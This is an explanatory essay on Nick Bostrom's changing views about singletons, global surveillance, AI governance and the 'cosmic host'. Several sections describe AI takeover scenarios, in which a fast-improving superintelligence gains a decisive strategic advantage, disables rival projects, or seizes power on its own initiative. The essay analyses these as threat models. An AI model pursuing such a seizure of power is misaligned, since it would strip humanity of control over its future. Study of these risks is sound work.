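# Nick Bostrom's changing views on singletons, surveillance and AI-led futures

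## What a singleton is and why Bostrom thought one likely

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and directed it until it closed in 2024. Much of his work concerns humanity's long-run future, and he has returned repeatedly to the question of who or what should hold ultimate power over it. His main texts on this question are a short 2005 note on the "singleton", the book *Superintelligence* (2014), a 2019 paper on dangerous inventions and global surveillance, a 2024 paper on the norms a superintelligent machine might be obliged to follow toward powers greater than humanity, a 2025 proposal about the ownership of leading AI companies, and a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

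Superintelligence here means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. If alignment fails, one possible result is an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold ultimate power against human wishes, whether or not people survive. A takeover by one system would create a singleton, but many events that don't involve machines could also create one. Bostrom had the concept well before he wrote his book on AI.

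### The definition and its test cases

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

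A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could have both powers. A friendly superintelligent machine is a singleton if no other entity is strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A world government on Earth, even one with complete control of the planet, is not a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lie within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

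Bostrom's oddest example of a singleton is a moral code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor who complies, everyone else has an incentive to join, and it may become universal. If it is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across society, Bostrom counts it as a singleton. This stretches the word "agency", since nobody makes decisions on the code's behalf. He accepts that because he is interested in what all his examples share, which is the ability to solve global coordination problems, where parties acting separately produce a result they would all have preferred to avoid. In *Superintelligence* he made that ability the defining feature of a singleton, and his examples there range from a democracy to an alien overlord.

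In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998), who said he was still looking for a really good definition, wrote that a singleton could have one mind or contain a great many independent ones. The concept did not imply any particular goal, and his example was a liberal one, in which the singleton leaves humans and their successors free to pursue their own aims without coercion. The 2005 note adds that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security and otherwise leaving people alone.

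Bostrom's 1998 message differs from his 2005 note in tying the concept of a singleton to global efficiency, which rules out a wasteful scramble for resources. A stupid and wasteful world dictatorship would have both of the powers in the 2005 definition but would presumably fail the 1998 test. The later definition is more useful for asking who rules, but it doesn't imply that the ruler acts sensibly.

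### Reasons to want one, and to fear one

Why would anybody favour such a thing? Bostrom names four coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even when no war follows, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. A race to colonise space could burn up the resources that make colonisation worthwhile, as the economist Robin Hanson predicted in a 1998 model of interstellar settlement without central control. A state or small group with a sudden technological lead could harm everyone else or seize enormous wealth. (That group might well become a singleton itself. Bostrom's point is that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more evenly.)

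His fourth problem is evolution. "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes futures in which competition among minds gradually eliminates traits that don't help them compete. Play, art and leisure disappear first. Consciousness might follow, if minds hand over more and more of their functions to efficient modules that feel nothing. The resulting civilisation could be complex, intelligent and productive, yet contain nobody for whom life is worth living. Individuals cannot prevent this by opting out, because those who drop the disadvantageous traits outcompete those who keep them. Only an agency with power over the whole population could change which traits evolution favours.

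In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) applied similar worries to AI policy. Jurisdictions that protect digital workers from mistreatment might lose business to those that do not. A superintelligence might discover a doomsday device that is cheap to build once invented. One possible response they list is to favour paths of development that give some actor an overwhelming lead. That actor could then, if necessary, stabilise the world by controlling the dangerous technology or monitoring its use.

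Bostrom himself raises the main objection, which is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, not just one state. Today, competitors can overtake a ruinous state, neighbours can intervene, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions can seep in, and its reformers can point to better-run societies. None of this can happen to a bad singleton, because there are no other societies outside it. Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. That helps against stagnation, but it is a precaution taken by a singleton that is already good, so it doesn't answer the objection about bad ones.

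Creating a singleton is also dangerous, especially if one nation tries to impose it on others that can fight back. The military theorist Zweibelson (2023) describes a "singleton paradox" for security policy, in which an AI singleton could either end war or set off a catastrophic one between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build one.

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, good or bad. Bostrom called the question open but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not". Some of his reasons are stronger than others.

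One of Bostrom's arguments is that people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies, and that extrapolating this trend leads to a single unit. This is weak evidence. Larger units often formed in competition with other units, and a world state would have no external rival to hold it together. Empires also broke up during the twentieth century, and the number of sovereign states rose. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, so another catastrophe might speed up integration. But even after those wars, governments declined to give up their supremacy. He expects surveillance, lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to form, but cryptography to make some kinds harder.

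A remark at the very end of the note is more persuasive. It says that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable because new security technologies could let it stop every internal challenge. That would support the claim that a singleton will form "eventually", because even a small chance in each century adds up. If each century brings a fixed chance *p* that a singleton forms, and no singleton ever dissolves, the chance of still being without one after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 per cent, that is about 60 per cent after ten centuries and below 1 per cent after a hundred. Bostrom does not set out this arithmetic, and *p* need not stay fixed. If independent colonies spread widely enough before any singleton forms, *p* could drop to almost nothing. The likelihood of a singleton therefore depends a good deal on whether something causes one to form sooner. The candidate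 Bostrom took most seriously was a breakthrough that gives one agency a decisive lead.

### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

*Superintelligence* examines that possibility for AI. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. An essay later published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treated the term as a key to understanding how Silicon Valley thinks about AI.

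Whether anyone gains such an advantage depends largely on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

*I* is the system's intelligence. *O* is optimisation power, roughly the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply nearly all of *O*. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. If *R* stays constant and the system supplies all of *O*, growth is exponential. If *R* falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still. In one example, a system has been doubling in capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the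 system has improved a thousandfold. Bostrom offers these growth curves only as illustrations, and says that the true shape of *R* near the human level is poorly understood.

He then compares takeoff speeds with the gaps between rivals in past technology races. In six races of the nuclear and space age, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite, the leader was one to sixty months ahead of the nearest follower. A takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would be shorter than almost any of these gaps, so the first project would finish before the second started. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably advance side by side.

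The intermediate case is less obvious. Suppose a takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The two projects' takeoffs overlap, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought that could be enough time for the leader to disable its competitors for good.

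An actor with such an advantage may not use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. Bostrom lists several things that tend to restrain people: they get diminishing returns from more resources, they observe moral limits, they cannot foresee how a coup will turn out, and conspirators have reason to fear each other. Conspirators who succeed together may later be excluded themselves, because if sixty people out of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five.

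He argues that these restraints might not hold back a superintelligent AI. It might value resources without limit, see the consequences more clearly, and have no internal factions. The AI might also hold the advantage itself, even if the project that built it believed otherwise. The values of the resulting singleton would determine the future. This is why so much of the book is about how to give a machine good values, including proposals for letting it work them out for itself.

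The argument depends on its premise about speed, which some early readers doubted. In an online discussion of the chapter, opened by Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a very fast jump would give a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. This was partly because a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest share of world output, and governments would be more likely to confiscate its assets than to fall to it. Bostrom noted in 2025 that the capital needs of leading AI firms were rising into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A firm with a budget of a hundred billion would need only a hundredfold productivity gain to reach the same output. The point about confiscation has not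 weakened, and may have grown stronger, since a government would find it hard to overlook a firm of that size.

If no project pulls far enough ahead, the result is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers are at the top and none can control the rest. Bostrom did not consider this a safe alternative to a singleton. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, he considers a world in which cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under light regulation and strong property rights. Wages fall to about the cost of running the substitutes, possibly below what a person needs to live. Owners of capital receive all the income and become very rich, while everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. Digital minds can copy themselves far faster than people can have children, so if newcomers draw on a common pool of resources, the population grows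 until each has barely enough. Requiring parents to provide for their offspring from their own wealth would avoid that particular outcome.

These are the pressures described in "The Future of Human Evolution", now acting at digital speed. The economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful about work, and expects smart machines to keep complementing human labour, though not always that of the same people. The summary also states that the book's brief treatment of multipolar worlds did not reflect a consensus, since Hanson, for example, thinks such worlds are more likely than a singleton.

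Bostrom also worried about competition before the transition. In his model of an AI race, precautions slow a team down, so a close contest pushes every team to cut them. He proposed collaborating early, while nobody yet knows who will benefit most, starting with a shared declaration he called the common good principle. *Superintelligence 28* reports the principle as saying that nobody should build superintelligence except "for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve moral ideals that most people hold in common. Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, replied there that the race model was probably too simple, since customers may reward careful firms and safety work can improve a product. A plainer weakness is that the principle is easy to endorse before anyone is ahead but does not bind the winner afterwards.

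Others reject the singleton itself. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues for decentralisation on the grounds that civilisation is already a superintelligence aligned with human interests, and that work towards a well-meaning AI singleton could equally well help build a different one.

### Who should own a leading AI project

The common good principle leaves open who would own the machine. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives an answer that seems modest compared with the earlier work. He proposes that one or more companies develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) under a regulatory framework set by government. The proposal includes shares open to buyers worldwide, stronger corporate governance than usual, and legal protection against expropriation. He says that the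 existing arrangement is already close to this, and that the model is as much a reason to resist moves away from it, such as nationalisation, as a plan for reform.

His fullest example is a single listed American company. Foreign governments, including rivals, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. Different classes of share carry one, ten or a thousand votes. The company spreads its data centres over several countries so that no single government can seize everything. A group of states might also hold cryptographic keys, so that enough of them acting together could halt the machines if the US government broke its promises.

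The reasoning is that investors protect what they own, so rich and powerful people with a stake in the company have a reason to defend property rights. A rival state that expects a share of the profits also has somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage.

Bostrom is agnostic on whether there should be one company or several. If AGI is basically another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it carries a risk of misaligned superintelligence, the leading company needs to be able to pause while its researchers test safeguards, and close competitors would prevent that. In that case he would allow the host government to license a single company and suppress or merge the rest. The proposal would then resemble the scenario in the 2014 book, where one project is far ahead. The difference he stresses is that both the company and the host government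 would have to approve any dangerous step, whereas in a state-run project the government alone decides.

The main alternative is a national programme on the model of the Manhattan Project. Bostrom objects to this partly on grounds of fairness, because an American state project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. Even if all Americans had equal stakes, he estimates that the project's ownership would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is total concentration, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership.

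The comparison measures only how widely shares are distributed. In his own example, founders could hold stock with a thousand times the voting power of ordinary stock. Open investment may well spread income more widely, but it would not necessarily spread control, which matters more for a technology that might confer a decisive strategic advantage.

An international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, would be more inclusive than a national programme. Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world or move as fast as a company, and it would need large public funds. He also thinks that treaties are a weaker foundation than property law. Britain worked on the atomic bomb under a wartime agreement that promised continued cooperation, but the United States cut Britain off in 1946. Owners of American shares, including foreigners, can at least sue under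 the Constitution. None of these designs would remove competitors without a binding agreement among the capable states or pressure from one of them.

Critics responded when the paper appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. According to the forum's summary page, Wei Dai objected that the plan rewards founders and early investors for having increased the risk of extinction. Bostrom answered that societies should be slow to confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules, and that steeply progressive taxes, short of confiscation, would be compatible with the model.

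Another commenter observed that Chinese law offers investors no credible protection. Bostrom replied that this affects how likely a Chinese version is, not how desirable it would be. The distinction is sound, but he recommends open investment largely because it is practicable, so an objection about likelihood weakens his case for it. In response to another complaint, he conceded that the model does little about an AI that tries to seize power on its own initiative, and said that every rival model has the same gap. He told a reader who wanted AGI stopped altogether that the paper compares ways of developing it and does not address whether anyone should.

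In a preamble to the LessWrong version, Bostrom wrote that he was putting the proposal forward because it seemed useful to have the option worked out for comparison, not out of "a very high level of conviction". He added in the discussion that he could easily imagine coming to favour something else. The proposal is meant to cover only the years between the present and full superintelligence. He expects that governance may then need fundamental changes, and that the people making them may have superintelligent advisers.

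## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the option of global surveillance

The ownership proposal relies on existing states to keep order and honour property rights. Six years earlier, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked whether a world of such states could survive everything its scientists might invent. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which he attributed to luck, and could not put it back if it did.

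Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Closing the physics departments would have made expelled students wonder why, and some would have guessed correctly. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and face execution on the spot for owning banned materials.

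### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is today's world order, which he defines by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited, and there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic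 residual", would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In a population of 7.7 billion, roughly the 2019 figure, that would be about 1.16 billion deaths. As a share of population, this is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what could justify drastic political change. He thought that even people suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions.

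Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would have little experience of fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and sustain the fire until it had consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has not done detailed calculations, and an imaginary planet is no evidence about Earth, but the example illustrates why having avoided catastrophe so far is weak reassurance.

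### Four types of vulnerability

The battery-and-glass bomb, or "easy nukes", is Bostrom's example of a type 1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilisation with it. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to prepare a pathogen that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation.

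In type 2a, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike" scenario, a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side attacks first survives largely unharmed, so even actors with ordinary motives have a strong reason not to wait. In a footnote, he also classes a race to build superintelligence as type 2a, because of the pressure to cut precautions.

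Type 2b involves a great many actors who each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. The example is a climate so sensitive that emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. Type 0 is an accident from a hidden risk. Even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead, because they expected more benefit than harm. One example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider that outcome extremely unlikely, but their calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

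### Four ways to stabilise the world

A civilisation in a vulnerable world could, in principle, save itself by restricting technological development, changing people's motives, making preventive policing extremely effective or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom sees limited promise in the first two.

A general halt to technology would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing. It would also mean permanent stagnation, which would itself be an existential catastrophe because civilisation would survive but never reach its technological potential. Bostrom does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he advises against work on enriching uranium by laser and favours better monitoring of disease outbreaks. These measures give people more time to prepare, but they do not solve the problem of a technology against which defence remains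 much harder than attack.

One problem with trying to change people's motives is the number of people involved. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a population of 7.7 billion, one in a million is 7,700 people. The world has about 500 to 600 cities with over a million inhabitants, so even if nine in ten of these people failed, the remaining 770 would outnumber the large cities.

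Suppose that some programme of moral education halved the 7,700. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reason is that nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require, and each order of magnitude seems about equally likely. It might take one person, or ten, or a thousand. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the possibilities span *D* orders of magnitude, the probability of that is

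log₁₀ 2 / *D* ≈ 0.30 / *D*

This is 10 per cent with three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent with six. Bostrom states the assumption and the result but not the formula. The benefit could also be zero. If each attacker can kill a million people, about 1,155 attackers are enough to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and 3,850 willing people are still more than enough.

Persuasion is more likely to work in type 2a, where persuading two or three governments might be enough, than in type 2b, where nearly everyone would have to be convinced. Bostrom guesses that half the world's people might take the damaging action for a gain of less than 1 per cent of their income.

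The remaining options are policing and global governance. Policing is the main remedy for type 1 vulnerabilities. Global governance is the remedy for type 2a, and can also compel states that refuse to police their own territory or cut their emissions. Domestic surveillance may even make type 2a worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda efficiently. For a race to superintelligence, the relevant part of Bostrom's analysis is therefore global governance, and the surveillance that made the paper famous is secondary.

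The global governance Bostrom describes has a narrower job than a singleton, because it has to solve only the most serious coordination problems. It need not be fully legitimate. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough. Neither global governance nor preventive policing offers much protection against type 0 vulnerabilities, where well-coordinated people make an honest mistake, and Bostrom says only that the two together would stabilise "most vulnerabilities".

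### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom sketches a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own.

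The sketch includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a variant, the system sends anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten vote that it deserves a closer look. Bostrom gave the parts Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

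Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Monitoring 7.7 billion people at that price would cost $1.08 trillion, which is less than 1 per cent only if world GDP exceeds $108 trillion. In 2019 world GDP was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. The claim holds for that year only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and gives a total well over $120 trillion. That measure is generous to his claim because cameras and chips cost much the same everywhere, though officers' wages vary.

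The gap is too small to affect the argument. It matters more that $140 is a hypothetical price and that Bostrom doesn't estimate the real one. He adds that at $140 the system would probably save money overall by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. Inverse, a technology news site, reported $140 as the price of each tag, which leaves out the yearly cost of running the system.

### A reason in favour, and "turnkey totalitarianism"

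Bostrom asserts that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He declines to judge whether stronger surveillance or global governance would be desirable overall, and says he will discuss almost none of the drawbacks. He does list some: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology would be as hard to correct as a bad singleton.

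Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system once a black ball was in sight. Even with decades of obvious nuclear danger, the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament. With a type 1 technology, there might be only hours or days of warning. A laboratory might publish a result, and the following week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Because a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, it would have to exist in advance, perhaps mostly idle.

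Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it "means incurring a risk" even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory home cameras that officials activate only with a warrant. The officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when worse people took over.

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to approve the system before it could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed. He thinks such a system could be both effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

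Bostrom also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one that a government would otherwise rush to build in a crisis. This assumes that a frightened government would keep the safeguards it inherited. It might remove them, and would then have a working system years earlier than if it had started from nothing. He concedes in a note that people might subvert a well-intentioned project, and that even an uncorrupted one might inspire copies without the same democratic protections.

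### Objections and replies

Very few people want to kill millions, and those who do may lack the skill. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Catherine Brewer (2022) questioned the premises of the hypothesis, weighed the costs of surveillance, and concluded that ubiquitous worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. Bostrom can reply that a type 1 technology, by definition, needs little skill, and that groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda did seek nuclear and biological weapons. The rarity of would-be mass killers therefore mostly affects how likely a type 1 vulnerability is, but it still counts against building the system now, because on his own account the strength of the case for it depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

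Targeted measures might be enough, and Bostrom suggests starting with them. His examples include checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody can simply buy a machine. He warns that these measures cover only some scenarios and might work only for a while.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, arguing that researchers should map the space of possible technologies and locate the black balls while they are still in the urn. He compares this to the work of a good car mechanic, who can find a fault among thousands of parts because he has a mental map of how they fit together. But a map of black balls would itself be dangerous. Nielsen observes that knowing a simple recipe for destruction exists may be almost enough to obtain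 it. After the weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted in an interview at a very simple bomb, a physicist who read the interview worked out a design. Someone would have to keep the map secret, and Bostrom's doubts about scientific secrecy would apply to it too.

Surveillance could also bring about the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which creeping totalitarianism radicalises people and enlarges the apocalyptic residual, the group of would-be destroyers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for such an effect, and Bostrom's halving argument also applies in reverse. On the same assumption, doubling the number of would-be destroyers adds only 5 to 10 per cent to the risk.

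The rulers themselves are a more direct danger. The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), argues that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk, and that broad, rapid technological progress could reduce it. The first claim is the stronger one. Twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of their own subjects, and Bostrom, in a footnote, treats regimes that devastate their own populations as a special case of type 2a in his typology. Rapid progress is less convincing as a substitute for policing. It may produce an antidote sooner, but a vaccine, for example, would have to reach almost everyone to protect against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

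Nielsen is extremely hesitant about Bostrom's option but asks whether anyone could design surveillance that makes people freer. He calls this idea "provably beneficial surveillance", using "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, mathematical ones where possible. He is encouraged that companies like Apple seem to have done relatively little harm, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German. He also notes that past surveillance states had little outside oversight, which leaves obvious improvements to try. The comparison with Apple is of limited help because, as he grants, Apple has no power of life and death over him, whereas the operators of the Panopticon could send armed police.

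The last objection concerns presentation. Bostrom spoke about the urn and the tags at the TED conference in Vancouver on 17 April 2019. Two days later, Business Insider published *An Oxford philosopher who's inspired Elon Musk thinks mass surveillance might be...* (2019), a headline that ended "the only way to save humanity from doom". Futurism wrote that, given a choice between constant watching and the end of civilisation, Bostrom "seems to think the former is a better option". Later that month, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran a similar headline, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, but also printed his answer. He said the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In it, he observes that two features of the world order leave civilisation exposed to a black ball, and that a general ability to cope would require both mass surveillance and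 ways of solving the worst global coordination problems.

That is an accurate account of the paper, but the journalists had some excuse. Bostrom published in a policy journal, opened with a box of policy implications, and spent far longer on the case for surveillance than on its costs. Near the end, he advises anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general solution. A busy official could easily remember the surveillance tag and forget the qualifier "pro tanto". Who decides also matters, because the trade between privacy and safety would bind everyone. Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to existential risk does not represent the values of most human beings.

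### The cost he described in 2024

By late 2023 Bostrom was discussing the dangers of surveillance, in an interview UnHerd released as *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023). He set out one of these dangers more fully in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The paper is mainly about the norms of powers greater than humanity, but in Appendix A2 he considers how delay might prevent superintelligence from ever arriving.

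The appendix compares two six-month pauses. In Scenario A, a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor works out how to build superintelligence but waits while it double-checks its safety mechanisms. Competitors will eventually catch up, which limits how long the pause can last. In Scenario B, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, anti-AI campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium on running any advanced model. During the six months, opinion may harden, enforcement agencies may gain capacity and influence, and the ban may never end. Bostrom thinks voluntary local pauses are less likely to prevent superintelligence permanently than institutions that can monitor and police AI worldwide and may have an interest in expanding their own mandates.

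He also describes how AI could cause permanent stagnation. Rulers could use current or near-future systems to censor dissent automatically, and use lie detectors or sentiment analysis to deter forbidden thoughts. One ideology might then prevail everywhere forever, which may never have been possible before. Bostrom considers the present yearly risk of extinction quite low but is less sure about stagnation, because people might not recognise the decisive moment, which could come long before progress stops.

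None of this strictly contradicts the 2019 paper, which gave one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance and set most of the costs aside. In 2024 Bostrom described one of those costs, and again said he was not making an overall assessment. But his positions on AI are in tension. In 2019 he wanted global institutions that could regulate dangerous development races, and he counted the race to superintelligence as a possible example. He presented policing and governance as a way to let technology continue safely. In 2024 he feared that a body with the same powers might stop AI, which he saw as the most important technology.

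Bostrom's expectations about international agreements also differ. In 2019 he stressed that hold-outs and defections can delay agreement for decades, whereas in 2024 he worried that a global moratorium would last too long. Both could be right if such a regime is hard to create but also hard to dismantle once it has inspectors and powers.

Whether global monitoring is worth an added risk of permanent stagnation depends partly on whose interests count. Civilisation could recover from many of the disasters that meet the 2019 paper's threshold, but by definition not from permanent stagnation. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might therefore reject a global monitoring body that would prevent several recoverable disasters if it made permanent stagnation even slightly more likely, while someone concerned mainly with people now alive might accept it. Bostrom does not make this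 comparison in either paper.

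## The cosmic host and the case for deferring to its norms

Bostrom's fear of a ban that never ends is part of a larger argument in the same 2024 paper, "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", a draft written mostly in bullet points. The paper considers what humanity might owe to far greater powers when it builds a machine that could one day join them. It argues that such powers probably exist, and that they may care about places they do not control, influence those places indirectly, and uphold norms. If they do, humans have reason to respect those norms, and therefore to build any superintelligence so that it respects them too. The greater powers may even want humans to build it. Bostrom uses the word "probably" only for the claim that such powers exist.

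### Who the host might be

Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of everything that exists. He thinks one probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could exist.

Bostrom's own simulation argument describes one way a cosmic host could exist. If advanced civilisations run great numbers of detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, then most minds with experiences like ours live in simulations. If we do, there is at least one simulator. A host could also exist if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, because it would then contain infinitely many civilisations, some of them extremely advanced. Bostrom does not rely on the observable part of the universe, which may well contain no other civilisation. Some theories of cosmic inflation, and perhaps string theory, imply a vast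 number of other universes. A god would also count as a host, and so would superintelligences that humans create in future, though whether those ever exist depends on what humans do.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is a harder case. Suppose a fair quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator arises who will create enormous numbers of people like us. If only one result happens, we might put the chance that we are in a simulation at about 50 per cent. If both happen, in different branches, simulated people far outnumber the others even after each branch gets half the weight, so we are probably in a simulation. But the weighted expected number of simulated people is the same with or without many worlds, and Bostrom concludes that the interpretation may make no practical difference to someone who values outcomes impersonally.

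Having so many routes makes it easy to accept that some host exists, but the routes lead to very different hosts. A simulator could end our world tomorrow, while a civilisation beyond the observable universe may never be able to send a signal here. Every later step in the argument has to hold for the host that actually exists, and a step that is plausible for simulators may fail for distant aliens.

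In *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), the religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon welcomed Bostrom's paper as a sign that secular transhumanists can no longer comfortably expect to merge with AI while remaining atheists about whatever functions as God. Bostrom's definition of the cosmic host is broad enough to include God, but his argument doesn't require a creator or a benevolent being.

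### Influence without contact

The host might care about a region it does not control, either because it is benevolent or because what happens there affects something else it wants. It might also be able to intervene but choose not to. Bostrom imagines parents who hope that their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject a serum that guarantees it, but although they still hope for this outcome, they refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy.

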